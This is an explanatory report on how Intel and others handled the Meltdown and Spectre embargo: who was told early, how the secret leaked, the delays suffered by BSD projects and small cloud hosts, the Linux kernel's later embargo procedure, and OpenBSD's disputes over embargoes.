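### What the companies told Congress

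In the House letter of 24 January, four Republican committee and subcommittee chairs asked why the companies had imposed an embargo, who had proposed it, when the authorities had heard, and whether anyone had considered the effect on sectors such as health care and energy. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* describes the questions. The committee published the replies on 22 February.

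Intel (2018) gave the fullest defence of the embargo. Because it sells components, Intel depends on computer makers, cloud hosts and others to get fixes to users. A small group therefore had to develop the fixes first, and a larger group then had to test and install them. Intel wanted secrecy until both groups had finished. It argued that telling more technology companies would probably not have sped up the work and would have made a leak more likely.

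The need for secrecy over the summer is hard to dispute, because no fixes were finished and a leak in July would have left every cloud host exposed for months. The claim that more recipients would not have helped is much weaker. Robinson said the Linux companies he fought to bring in had helped develop the fixes. The sudden progress after the November meeting also suggests that the companies already under the embargo would have worked faster if they had been free to talk.

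Asked about critical infrastructure, Intel reasoned that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low, because an attacker has to run code on the target machine and these systems rarely run unfamiliar software. It added that the people who maintain such equipment could not have helped to develop fixes. The committee had asked about health care as well as energy, but Intel's letter did not discuss the ordinary computers and servers that hospitals also run.

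Before publication, none of the seven companies disclosed the flaws to CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government team that warns the public about security problems. Intel nevertheless listed CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure among the standards behind its embargo.

The companies gave different reasons for this silence. Intel said that nobody had seen the flaws exploited and that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. Alphabet, Google's parent, said it left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments, as it always does. At the Senate hearing in July, Kim attributed Arm's silence to the complexity of "a very, very unprecedented event", Nextgov reported in *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Linton said the government could not have helped. "We only want people who can help solve the problem involved," he said (SC Magazine, 2018).

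Linton's rule makes sense for the months when engineers were writing fixes. By December, though, part of the problem was explaining two very technical flaws to the public and getting the fixes installed, which US-CERT and CERT/CC existed to help with. Manion thought the companies' process favoured secrecy too much, though he called it "reasonably successful" overall. He told the Senate that telling the US government earlier would at least have reduced the surprise, and that existing guidance allowed for it.

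He also acknowledged that a company that sells worldwide has difficulty deciding which governments to tell, since they are both customers and regulators. Microsoft has a programme that warns qualifying governments five days before it discloses a flaw. Publication was planned for 9 January, so that warning would have gone out on 4 January, one day after the flaws became public.

### Chinese customers before the US government

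On 28 January 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* set out the claims and the replies. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee who ran a security firm, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because, he said, the Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it might have shared the information "speculative and baseless". Lenovo said a confidentiality agreement covered what Intel had told it.

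Intel replied that it had followed standard practice by working first with industry, and that the embargo had ended early, before it could brief everyone it meant to, including the US government. The early end explains why the government got no notice at all, but only six days of the planned embargo remained when the news broke on 3 January. Intel had told one group of computer makers on 29 November, so even if the embargo had held, those companies would have known at least five weeks before the government.

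In July the Senate committee's chairman, John Thune, said it had confirmed that the telecommunications company Huawei also had advance notice. He called this "perhaps necessary" but a cause for concern given Huawei's ties to the Chinese government. Of the companies that had answered the committee, only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January. *Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"* (2018) includes excerpts from Thune's statement. IBM's message does not seem to have reached the Department of Homeland Security, which runs US-CERT, because an official there said the department had learned of the flaws from the news. Intel declined to testify, and CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* quoted Thune as saying that Intel "should have been here".

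No evidence has emerged that any of the three Chinese companies passed the information on. At Black Hat, a man in the audience said he was one of the Lenovo employees Intel had contacted. He said that only about a dozen people at the company had known, all in the United States, and that they had told the Chinese government nothing. He was hardly neutral, but Williams was reasoning from general practice and had no evidence about this case.

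Lenovo and Alibaba were reasonable companies to tell early, given what they had to do. Lenovo makes computers and had to get updates to its customers, and Alibaba ran China's largest cloud. Leaving them out because of their nationality would have exposed their customers. The Senate was right to worry about espionage, but that concern is a reason to limit how much detail goes out and how early, and perhaps to warn several governments at the same time. Telling Alibaba but not smaller cloud hosts, such as the American company Joyent, is harder to defend, because they had the same kind of customers to protect.

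### How the secret came out

The main defence of keeping the group small is that a larger one would have leaked sooner. Doerr made this argument at Black Hat, calling it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted six months when thousands of people across the industry were already working on the fixes.

The first clues came from work on the fix. Linux developers work in public, and from November they discussed page table isolation on open mailing lists. The Graz team had posted an early version, called KAISER, on 4 May 2017, before Horn's first report, as a defence against a lesser problem that let attackers find where the kernel sits in memory. This gave the developers a true and fairly dull explanation for the change, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, used it when he merged part of the work on 18 December.

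The developers' hurry gave the secret away. Torvalds accepted the change one day after a kernel release, when it would normally have waited for the next one. Old emails suggested that developers also meant to add page table isolation to earlier versions of Linux, even though it slowed computers down. By 20 December Jonathan Corbet, a veteran Linux writer, thought it had "all the markings of a security patch" with a deadline. Amazon had warned its cloud customers to expect a wave of restarts on 5 January.

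The Linux patch treated AMD's processors as vulnerable along with Intel's, and would have slowed them unnecessarily, since they were not affected by Meltdown. On 26 December Tom Lendacky, an AMD engineer, revealed too much when he wrote to the public Linux list that AMD's chips did not allow the kind of speculative access to protected memory that the patch guarded against. Nobody had publicly connected the patch with speculation before. "That was the trigger," Chris Williams of The Register told The Verge.

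Some published research on the subject was already available. In July, the security researcher Anders Fogh had described his failed attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution, which showed roughly what a successful attack would look like. On 2 January, The Register published what it had pieced together.

The embargo collapsed the next day. According to Gruss's timeline, which is apparently in Austrian time, a programmer known as @dougallj wrote on Twitter at 08:32 that he could extract a secret bit through speculative execution, and published his code at 09:58. Twenty minutes later the Graz team told Intel that the embargo would probably not hold. At 11:01 @dougallj reported that he could read kernel memory. At 15:28, more than five hours after the first code was public, another outsider, Erik Bosman, posted the demonstration that The Verge calls the tipping point. The Graz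 team got permission to publish at 18:48 and did so at 23:27.

In these accounts, no recipient leaked the flaws on purpose. People outside the embargo worked them out from public patches, published research and one careless email, which came from one of the three companies Project Zero had told on the first day. This doesn't prove that a wider embargo would have been safe. It would have included more engineers who might want to explain in public why their product was fine, and more open-source projects with patches to hide. But excluding CERT/CC or a small cloud host did not make the Linux patches less visible.

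Those who notify more widely also have a fairly good record of avoiding leaks. Manion said that in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, organisations that CERT/CC had notified caused "a few leaks", and he knew of none from US-CERT. He thought a secret of this size was unlikely to survive a long embargo, no matter how few people knew it.

If that is right, the small circle may have made an early end to the embargo more likely, because it made the work take longer. Google lost 45 days, and the companies in the circle went five months without talking freely to one another. If the kernel developers had known in June, they could perhaps have merged page table isolation over the summer at an ordinary pace, attracting less attention. But they would also have had to keep the reason quiet for longer, so this is far from certain. Katie Moussouris, who helped to write the international standards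 on disclosure, was more forgiving and told The Verge that the outcome was "probably the best that could have been done".

A leak also does less harm as publication approaches, as in the first section's example of two cloud hosts. On 29 November, when Intel was already writing to computer makers, a leak could have taken away at most 41 days of preparation, and much of the Linux work was already public. From then on, Intel risked far less by telling CERT/CC, the BSD projects and smaller cloud hosts, and those groups had only a few weeks left to prepare.

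## Meltdown and Spectre: what happened to those who were not told

When Meltdown and Spectre became public on 3 January 2018, most organisations without advance notice had prepared nothing. Some had a fix within days, while others needed until spring or summer. Much depended on whether they could install someone else's fix or had to write their own.

### The BSD projects

The BSD projects had to write their own fixes. Each has its own kernel, so their developers could copy the idea behind Linux's page table isolation but not the code. They also had to build the isolation into delicate code that runs every time a program hands control to the kernel.

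Of these projects, only FreeBSD was notified at Christmas. Losh (2018), a FreeBSD developer, wrote in *Spectre & Meltdown* that his project heard "with no time to cope" and that the other BSDs found out on release. Most dates in this table come from the projects' own announcements.

| Project | Notice before 3 January | Meltdown fix in development code | Meltdown fix for released versions |
|---|---|---|---|
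| DragonFly BSD | None | 5 January | Undecided on 6 January |
| NetBSD | None | Begun 7 January, complete 21 January | July, in NetBSD 8.0 |
| FreeBSD | About 11 days | Mid-January | 14 March |
| OpenBSD | None | By 23 February | 1 March |

FreeBSD was briefed through a connection with Intel. The donor-funded FreeBSD Foundation, which supports the project, already worked with Intel and arranged for FreeBSD's security officer to attend, according to its *Spectre and Meltdown in FreeBSD* (2018). The Foundation also employed Konstantin Belousov, a specialist in the system's memory management, who wrote the fix. NetBSD and DragonFly protect their users in the same way and had the same work to do. If FreeBSD differed from them only in its connection with Intel and perhaps its size, its head start was favouritism, though it was too short to do much good.

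On 8 January FreeBSD's security officer told users that late notice had delayed the fixes, and hoped to finish the code that week and test it the next (Tetlow, 2018, *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*). People running a released version waited until 14 March, 70 days after the flaws were published (FreeBSD Project, 2018, *Speculative Execution Vulnerabilities*). That fix covered only version 11.1 on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Users of the older 10.x versions and of 32-bit machines had to wait longer (Tetlow, 2018, *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-18:03.speculative_execution*).

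One developer, Maxime Villard, did most of the work at NetBSD. On 21 January, in *Current state of SVS and Meltdown* (Maxime, 2018), he announced that he had committed the last part of the Meltdown fix but could not confirm that it worked. He had tried two demonstration exploits on his own computer, and both failed even with the protection switched off. He asked for help from anyone who had a working exploit or knew the processors well enough to check his code. Microsoft had built its own exploit by the previous October.

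Two weeks later, Villard (2018), in *Recent Security Affairs*, described NetBSD's fix as stable, but only on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines. Moving it to the versions most people run would take "a significant effort", and the project's security team was short of people. InfoQ's *NetBSD 8.0 Brings Spectre V2/V4, Meltdown, and Lazy FPU Mitigations, and More* (2018) reported the first major release with the protection in July, more than six months after the flaws became public.

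DragonFly, the smallest of the four by most accounts, was the fastest. Its lead developer, Matthew Dillon, dated the first part of his fix 12:45 Pacific time on 3 January (*Intel user/kernel separation MMU bug fix part 1/3*, Dillon, 2018). If the times are right, he had begun almost two hours before the Graz researchers published. On 5 January, *Intel Meltdown bug mitigation in master* (Dillon, 2018) announced that the fix was in the development code, though not fully tested. It slowed ordinary programs by about 5%, and those that call on the kernel constantly, such as databases, by 10–30%. A day later, after fixing some minor bugs, Dillon called it stable in *Meltdown and Spectre information update* (Dillon, 2018), but he still didn't know whether he could move it into the released version.

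OpenBSD took until late February. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that only the largest companies had received advance information. Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug* quoted an interview in which he called this "selective disclosure". Readers replied that OpenBSD had brought this on itself by breaking earlier embargoes. Even if that were true, it would not explain why NetBSD and DragonFly heard nothing.

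The developers of OpenBSD and illumos, two free operating systems, received no notice of the flaws and exchanged ideas for weeks as they worked on fixes. On 6 January, OpenBSD developer Philip Guenther and an illumos engineer spent six hours in a coffee shop, where some of OpenBSD's design work took place, as the engineer recounts in *A long two months* (2018). The two projects were ready at almost the same time. Slashdot's *OpenBSD Releases Meltdown Patch* reported OpenBSD's fix on 23 February, and OpenBSD (2018) published a patch for its released versions on 1 March, 57 days after the flaws became public.

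### Linux developers who could not talk to one another

Linux companies were inside the embargo, but Intel kept them from working together. Normally the kernel's security team receives a report, brings in the right developers and works with the distributors on one fix. Kroah-Hartman told a conference in August 2018 that Intel had instead "siloed" SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, and that each had worked alone and come up with a different solution. He said kernel developers "yelled" at Intel and pleaded with it until it let them talk to each other in the last week of December 2017 (eWeek, 2018).

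Lutomirski (2018), a kernel developer, estimated in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that only a handful of developers outside Intel who worked mainly on the shared kernel had timely notice. These developers had no way to reach their counterparts at the distributors. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, tried to get the maintainers informed around a meeting in late October, and he said the work seemed to speed up once they were.

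Kroah-Hartman said that two other distributors were also left out. Intel never told Oracle, he said, and Debian "was not allowed to be part of the disclosure". He thought this left most of the world unprepared, because most systems run Debian or a kernel that their owners build themselves. He repeated the point in *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux* (Kroah-Hartman, 2018) but gave no figures for it.

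Debian was still better placed than the BSD projects, because it could take a finished fix from the kernel's maintainers. The maintainers released their current and long-term versions with page table isolation on 5 January, two days after the news broke, and Linode (2018), a cloud host, offered one of them to its customers that day. Distributors that supported older kernels had a harder job. Even in August, Kroah-Hartman warned that Linux 4.4, a version from 2016 that many systems still used, lacked some fixes.

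The separation harmed the Spectre fixes most. Developers had a public explanation for page table isolation, but they could not mention speculative execution without revealing Spectre. On a panel three weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, Corbet said that the Spectre patches were clearly in poor shape when the embargo ended and that some did not fix what they were supposed to (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*).

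Participants disagreed on whether more openness would have helped. In January 2018 Kroah-Hartman wrote that developers would have fixed Meltdown sooner if it had been "semi-public". Igor Seletskiy, chief executive of the Linux company CloudLinux, replied in *How to deal with reporters who don't want their bugs fixed?* (Seletskiy, 2018) that the half-public work on Meltdown had started the rumours that forced early disclosure. He is probably right about the rumours. But Intel could have let engineers at SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical talk to each other privately without making anything more public, since all three companies already knew the secret.

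### Small cloud hosts and their Slack channel

The largest cloud hosts were ready early. By 3 January Amazon had protected almost all its servers, according to Fortune (2018). Two days later, Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, wrote that all the major cloud companies had installed the available fixes.

Smaller hosts were only beginning to find out what they needed. Scaleway, a French host, said the hardware makers had given it incomplete information. Scaleway's Edouard Bonlieu contacted two other hosts, Packet and OVH, about sharing information. With DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr, they set up a Slack channel to share news of fixes as they became available. DatacenterDynamics quoted Packet's Nathan Goulding as saying this had cut short "a painfully slow game of telephone".

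The channel grew to more than 25 smaller hosts. One of Linode's directors called the links that members shared there "absolutely critical", according to Digital Journal's *In rare show of unity, cloud firms team up to patch Meltdown* (2018). Within about a week, Amazon and members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams joined too. The flaws were already public by then, so helping did not risk a leak. The channel shows that competing hosts could organise themselves quickly, and that a chipmaker could have used a similar group to reach many of them at once before publication, although that group would have needed rules about secrecy.

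Linode announced on 4 January that it had postponed all unrelated maintenance and arranged to speak to its hardware suppliers the next day. On 10 January, a week after learning of the flaws, Linode (2018) told customers that it had to restart their servers and that they could not choose another time, and apologised for the short notice and downtime. Amazon, by contrast, had announced its restarts before the flaws were public.

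Divio, which hosts websites built with the Django software, learned of the flaws when the embargo broke. Its operating system did not yet have all the fixes, so it disabled access to many functions and put its customers' sites into read-only mode. Three weeks after the flaws were published, its platform was still not fully back to normal. Katie McLaughlin of Divio told the January panel that "no one died", but added that the company did not host life-critical systems and that she doubted this approach would work for larger services.

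Joyent complained that its rivals had a six-month head start. That is close to right for Google, whose response team had known for about 170 days. Digital Journal reported that the largest hosts as a group had at least 60 days, but the exact date Amazon learned of the flaws is still unknown.

Even 60 days' notice would have made a great difference to Joyent, because it had no supplier to wait for. It ran its cloud on illumos, so it had to write a kernel fix as well as restart its servers. OmniOS, another project based on illumos, credits Joyent with the Meltdown work that the engineer in *A long two months* describes. The engineer's team asked Intel for information after seeing the first public speculation on 1 January. Intel answered on 3 January, after it had gone public. The patches were not out for review until late February. Joyent then told customers in *TPS-2018-004 Intel Security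 Findings "Meltdown" and "Spectre* (2018) that it was installing them across its cloud and restarting the physical servers.

In the first section's example of two cloud hosts, the large host had a stronger claim to the technical details because it wrote its own virtualisation software. Joyent was small but had the same claim because it wrote its own operating system. If companies that have code to write should be told first, Intel should have told Joyent before many larger hosts that only needed to install somebody else's fix.

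### CERT/CC, the US government and the Senate hearing

CERT/CC and US-CERT, whose job was to explain the flaws to everyone else, read about them on 3 January along with the public. The first official advice, which Schneier and Fortune attributed to US-CERT, was to replace the processor. Schneier called this "ridiculous" and pointed out that people had no replacement to buy, since nearly every major processor of the past 20 years was vulnerable in some way. CERT/CC, which works closely with US-CERT, had to correct the advice.

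The advice had some basis, because only new chip designs could remove most of the flaws completely. But someone who had talked to Intel for an hour would have known that no such chips were for sale and that software updates were coming. The mistake probably did little damage, since few people replace a processor within a day. But the agencies lost credibility in the first hours, when hospitals and power companies most needed to know what to do.

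Manion told the Senate in July 2018 that because so many organisations were caught off guard, they spent considerable effort trying to understand the flaws and diverted attention from problems that may have been more urgent. He thought the publicity arguably exceeded the real risk. He said that people with a computer of their own might gain little from the updates, and that operators of industrial control systems should not install them without significant testing. CERT/CC could have prepared that guidance before publication if it had known about the flaws.

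He recommended modest changes within existing practice. He wanted companies to include more vendors and warn governments and more of the organisations that protect critical infrastructure. CERT/CC itself usually tells a wider group than the chipmakers did, and accepts that this makes a leak more likely.

Manion did not want one global coordinator to handle every such case, because he doubted it could cope with them all. CERT/CC already shared some reports with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and he suggested making that network more formal. Another option was a group of national response teams that agreed to keep embargoes and limit what they shared. He also mentioned non-governmental organisations or businesses independent of any one government.

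These proposals would have helped CERT/CC and probably the BSD projects, but they offered less to small hosts. Manion's examples of service providers that companies might tell early were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already knew. But he also said that a coordinator can help reach service providers when a flaw affects many of them, and this was the most practical route for a host such as Linode.

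Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then wrote to CERT/CC about how to improve coordination. In the letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), they argued that organisations that must test a fix extensively before installing it face significantly higher risks without timely notice. CERT/CC replied on 26 July. The concern about testing time applies to many operators, such as hospitals, that nobody had proposed to include while engineers were writing the fixes.

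### How much harm exclusion did

The clearest harm was longer exposure to a public flaw. FreeBSD's users waited 70 days for a fix and OpenBSD's waited 57, while users of the newest Linux kernels waited two days. These delays do not directly measure the harm of exclusion, because the projects would have needed time to prepare fixes whenever they started. That harm can be roughly estimated by assuming that they would have worked at the same speed with earlier notice.

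FreeBSD took about 81 days from its notice to the patch for version 11.1, so it would have needed notice by about 20 October to be ready on 9 January, the planned date. OpenBSD took 57 days and would have needed notice by mid-November. If Intel had told both on 29 November, when it wrote to a group of computer makers, FreeBSD might have finished around 18 February and OpenBSD around 25 January. That would have shortened exposure by more than three weeks for FreeBSD users and by five weeks for OpenBSD users, but would not have eliminated it. The gain might have been smaller, because both projects could learn from other people's patches in January and would have had fewer to learn from while working in secret.

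Intel had argued that telling more companies would probably not have sped up the work. DragonFly is a good test of that argument, at least for small projects. One developer there wrote a working Meltdown fix in about two days, so early warning would have been useful even with few staff. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, concluded that without the embargo DragonFly could have had the fix "5 months and 29 days sooner".

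That goes too far, because DragonFly develops in public, and a fix that appeared there in July would have shown attackers where to look while almost everyone else was unprotected. With a warning, Dillon could have written and tested the fix privately and published it when everyone else published theirs. Users of the development version would have received it two days sooner. Users of the released version might have gained more time, since in January he was still unsure whether the fix could be added to that version at all.

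DragonFly's quick patch also exposed more of the kernel than necessary. When the illumos engineer's team studied the first Linux and DragonFly patches on 5 January, it found that both left the kernel's program code visible in the memory of ordinary programs, although Meltdown could now read much less than before. The engineer thought that both groups had worked under time pressure. The illumos team, which had also not been told, nevertheless borrowed one of Dillon's methods for the first version of its own patch.

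Some of the worst fixes came from companies that had known about the flaws for months, so late notice does not explain all the bad fixes. Manion gave the Senate a list of problems. Intel's microcode made computers unstable. A Microsoft update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. Another, for Windows 7 and Server 2008, was more dangerous than the flaw it was meant to fix, because it let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer. Some antivirus programs stopped working with the Windows changes, and a widely used program for secure remote connections failed.

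Manion blamed the technical difficulty of the flaws and, in some cases, a lack of time. The difficulty seems the better explanation for Intel and Microsoft. The illumos team was careful and had no deadline, but while testing its patches it found that its own typing error had caused hardware errors on one older type of Intel processor. Being late sometimes helped. In February Villard held back on NetBSD's Spectre fix because people were reporting that processors misbehaved with the new microcode. FreeBSD and NetBSD probably lost more from starting late than from any faults in the fixes they finally released.

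Meltdown and Spectre burdened staff who were told early as well as those who were not. Kroah-Hartman said that all the kernel developers' Christmas holidays were ruined, and the illumos engineer spent almost two months on the problem. Even with early notice, that engineer would still have had to redesign how illumos enters its kernel. But early notice could have spared Linode its emergency week and Divio some of its weeks of disruption, because both spent much of their effort finding out what was happening and which fixes existed.

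Evidence of competitive loss is weaker. Corbet said that telling only the largest cloud providers put the rest at a disadvantage. This is plausible, since a customer who saw that Amazon was protected on the first day might well have wondered whether Joyent was too. But no figures show that customers left small hosts, and Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft told the panel that she did not know whether anyone had used the episode to change provider. Linton, speaking at Black Hat later that year, warned vendors against advertising their response to a shared flaw, but said that this had not been a problem with Meltdown and Spectre. No vendor seems to have marketed its response as Cloudflare did after Heartbleed.

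Users were exposed to risk, but no attacks on them through Meltdown or Spectre are publicly known from the embargo or from the weeks when the excluded groups were still working on fixes. The evidence is limited because reading memory this way leaves little trace in ordinary logs. One researcher told Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the National Security Agency or another country had used the flaw. Corbet mentioned rumours that someone had offered the flaws for sale before publication, but nobody has substantiated them.

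Linton told the Black Hat audience that the chipmakers had chosen the right parties "for the most part", although he had pushed for them to include others. Doerr defended keeping the group small to prevent leaks. Linton has a good case if success is measured by the number of computers protected. The largest clouds were ready on or soon after the first day, and Manion agreed that the big vendors' updates had protected many users at once. Kroah-Hartman's claim about Debian would weaken Linton's case, but the quick release of the kernel fixes limited the harm to Debian users.

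The result is worse if we count only those who had a fix to write. Robinson said that anyone who could add value should be included, and that some participants could receive less detail than others. OpenBSD, NetBSD, DragonFly and Joyent had kernels to repair, and each had written a Meltdown fix by the end of February. Linode and Divio needed to know only a date, that restarts were likely, and where to get the fixes. They could have been told this without being told how to read another customer's memory.

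## After 2018: Linux gains a place in hardware embargoes and OpenBSD stays outside

Intel's handling of Meltdown and Spectre angered both Linux developers and the BSD projects, but only Linux gained a standing arrangement as a result. In August 2019 the kernel's maintainers adopted a written procedure for embargoed hardware flaws, and within three months Intel, Microsoft and AMD had supplied contacts for it. OpenBSD has no such arrangement. Its developers had already quarrelled with two finders over embargoes, and Intel gave them no advance notice of Foreshadow, the next serious flaw.

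### What the kernel developers asked for

In slides from August 2018, Kroah-Hartman summed up the complaint that companies had received notice of the flaws but developers had not. A week later Jiri Kosina of SUSE opened the mailing-list discussion in which Lutomirski counted how few developers had heard in time. Kosina wrote that the year's embargoes had done permanent personal and commercial damage to almost everyone who worked on them. He asked how to put pressure on companies that handled embargoes irresponsibly, and what to press for.

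Foreshadow, which Linux developers call L1TF, lets a program read data from a processor core's fastest cache, including data that belongs to another virtual machine. Researchers reported it to Intel in January 2018 and it became public on 14 August, so the embargo was about as long as Meltdown's. But according to the kernel developer Thomas Gleixner, Intel told his colleagues "halfways early" this time and let everyone involved talk to each other. They still had trouble getting key people such as Kroah-Hartman included, and had to set up their own encrypted mailing list. Gleixner concluded that the company that controls a flaw's disclosure must tell developers in time, hold nothing back, and not restrict who may talk to whom.

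The developers disagreed about confidentiality agreements. One proposed that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the kernel, should arrange a standard agreement with chipmakers. Kroah-Hartman replied that some developers could not legally sign one. Torvalds said he never signs them. He had once been unable to sign an agreement about a flaw in Intel's processors because he worked for a competitor, and he found that not signing spared him legal worries when someone else leaked. Since then he had relied on informal promises, which Intel accepted. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, argued that company lawyers had probably left developers out in 2017 because there was no agreement, and that a ready-made one might have brought the developers in much earlier.

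Lutomirski wanted "the opposite of an NDA", with an informal promise of secrecy and a written statement that people working on a flaw could discuss it with each other regardless of what their employers had signed. He also wanted an end date, the right to publish patches on that date, and the right to refuse an extension. Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, compared this to a memorandum of understanding, and the maintainers used that form for their agreement.

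### How the procedure works

Anyone who finds a hardware flaw writes to a private, encrypted address that reaches Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner, all fellows at the Linux Foundation. Gleixner (2019), in *Documentation/process*, explained that chipmakers and researchers needed a contact with no ties to a vendor or distributor. This matters because chipmakers are wary of developers already talking to a rival, according to a remark quoted in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018).

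The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out the current rules. The person or company reporting the flaw describes it, lists the processors known to be affected, and is responsible for telling their makers. The three officers open an encrypted mailing list for that flaw alone. They also name the kernel developers with the right expertise, after each has promised to follow the rules. The reporter should then provide contacts for everyone else who knows or ought to know, a list that probably nobody had in 2017.

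Developers post and review patches on the list much as they would in public. They keep the resulting patches in a private repository, with separate versions for older kernels where needed. In 2018, fixes broke some older kernels because maintainers had missed earlier changes that the fixes relied on.

Anyone involved can suggest another expert. If the expert works for an organisation that already knows about the vulnerability, the developers ask that organisation. Otherwise they inform the reporter, who has five working days to object and needs a compelling reason. Silence counts as consent, so the reporter now has to make the case for excluding an expert. In 2017, Red Hat's Robinson had to argue for other Linux companies to be let in.

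Participants may not discuss the flaw outside the list or use shared resources, such as an employer's test systems, to work on patches. The second restriction probably means that embargoed patches get less testing than ordinary ones. Gleixner had warned in 2018 that the kernel relies on automatic testing services that cannot handle secret code.

The security team is not a formal body and cannot sign a confidentiality agreement, so the memorandum takes its place. Developers who break their promise lose access to the current flaw and to all future ones. Some companies doubted that this was enough. Gleixner quoted a manager at one hardware company who did not want to "bet his job on the list keeping things secret". Gleixner replied that the company had leaked many times and the kernel's security team never had.

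Eighteen organisations and projects have an ambassador, someone who explains the procedure to colleagues but does not automatically hear about flaws. They include Microsoft, Xen, Debian and Oracle, the last two of which Kroah-Hartman said were left out in 2017. None of the BSD projects has an ambassador. An organisation can ask to join, but its ambassador should ideally be well connected among Linux developers.

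The procedure sets no maximum embargo, so one as long as Foreshadow's seven months would still be possible. The parties negotiate a date and should take only the time they need to develop, test and prepare fixes. Lutomirski therefore got the right to publish on the agreed date but cannot refuse an extension. The maintainers object to delays for conference talks because the patches have to be kept up to date with a kernel that changes every day.

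### Who can see the patches early

Most later changes to *embargoed-hardware-issues.rst* only added or replaced ambassadors, according to the file's history in the Linux kernel stable tree, but two affected who learns of vulnerabilities before public disclosure.

The Linux kernel documentation first described the security team's job as coordinating embargoed flaws. Some people apparently took this to mean they could join to get early warning. In October 2023 the maintainers redefined the job as developing fixes and ruled out advance notice, after what Cook, in *Documentation*, called "a repeated misunderstanding". Under this rule, the kernel project publishes its patches to everyone at once, and a cloud host that only wants to prepare for restarts does not qualify for the list.

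The second change gave companies another way to get embargoed patches. Kroah-Hartman (2024) wrote in *Documentation* in July that many companies had tried to get around the procedure through "lies, subterfuge, and other side channels", sometimes with the help of unsuspecting lawyers. The maintainers now let an affected chipmaker pass the patches to its own response team, which can share them with "industry partners" for testing, validation and logistics. The chipmaker has to tell the kernel developers when it hands the patches over, and it takes responsibility for any leak that follows. The Linux kernel documentation still contained this rule in November 2026.

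The exception is practical because chipmakers already have contracts with their partners, and a large cloud host can test a patch on more machines than kernel developers have. But it also gives chipmakers back some of the control they had in 2017 over who receives patches early. A chipmaker must have a documented process for sharing patches, but it does not have to publish that process or tell the kernel developers which partners it chose. If it gives the patches to Amazon and not to a smaller host that could test them equally well, the smaller host has nobody at the kernel project to complain to. The rules also do not specify whether a partner may install the patches early, whereas Xen's advisories do.

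### Processor flaws in 2026

In August 2026 AMD warned of a new form of Spectre that affects its Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found a gap in one of Linux's defences. The defence clears the processor's predictions just before the kernel returns from a function, but two instructions run between the clearing and the return. An attacker who triggers an interrupt in that gap can corrupt the predictions again.

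The researchers demonstrated the full attack on one AMD processor, using a program with no special privileges. The attack located the kernel in memory in all ten attempts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026). In five of ten tests, it also found and read the file that holds scrambled passwords, taking 18 minutes on average.

The kernel already included a fix when the site reported the flaw on 9 August, so some Linux developers had almost certainly known in advance. Intel also knew, since it paid the researchers a bounty, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026). Linux users were therefore better placed than in January 2018.

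It is harder to judge how the BSD projects fared, because 凤凰网 did not mention them. It also gave no date for the first report to AMD, so its account does not show how long the embargo lasted. The Linux kernel's procedure does not require anyone to publish the recipients or the date of first notice once an embargo ends, so outsiders depend on what the finder or the chipmaker chooses to reveal. Requiring publication afterwards would reduce secrecy only slightly and would make favouritism easier to detect.

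The procedure also covers only part of the work. On 29 September VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, disclosed Branch Target Reuse, another Spectre attack that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that it targets the compilers that browsers, programming languages and the kernel use to translate programs into machine code as they run. Browser makers cannot rely on a Linux mailing list for notice of such a flaw. Somebody also has to reach the people who run the affected machines. In November, Google Cloud told customers who rent machines with AMD's Turin processors to install patches and then stop and restart the machines, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

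### OpenBSD's disputes over early fixes

OpenBSD's reputation for breaking embargoes comes from several cases. It had agreed to keep quiet in some of them, but in others nobody had asked it to.

| Flaw | What OpenBSD had agreed to | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Clash, 2017 | Secrecy until 30 May, according to the finder | Published fixes by 19 May | The finder accused it of breaking the embargo |
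| KRACK, 2017 | Secrecy until about the end of August | Published a fix on 30 August | The finder said he would tell it later in future |
| Lazy FPU, 2018 | Nothing | Published a fix by 13 June | The embargo ended about two months early |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Nothing | Had no notice | De Raadt complained about Intel |

OpenBSD was sceptical of embargoes before 2017. In May 2014 de Raadt declined to join another mailing list for security reports, saying that his developers were not paid for such work and that their process was "simply commit & publish". A month later de Raadt complained that OpenSSL had warned the developers of other systems about a set of flaws but not OpenBSD, which maintains its own version of the OpenSSL code. *Embargoes handling*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website critical of OpenBSD's security, quotes both messages.

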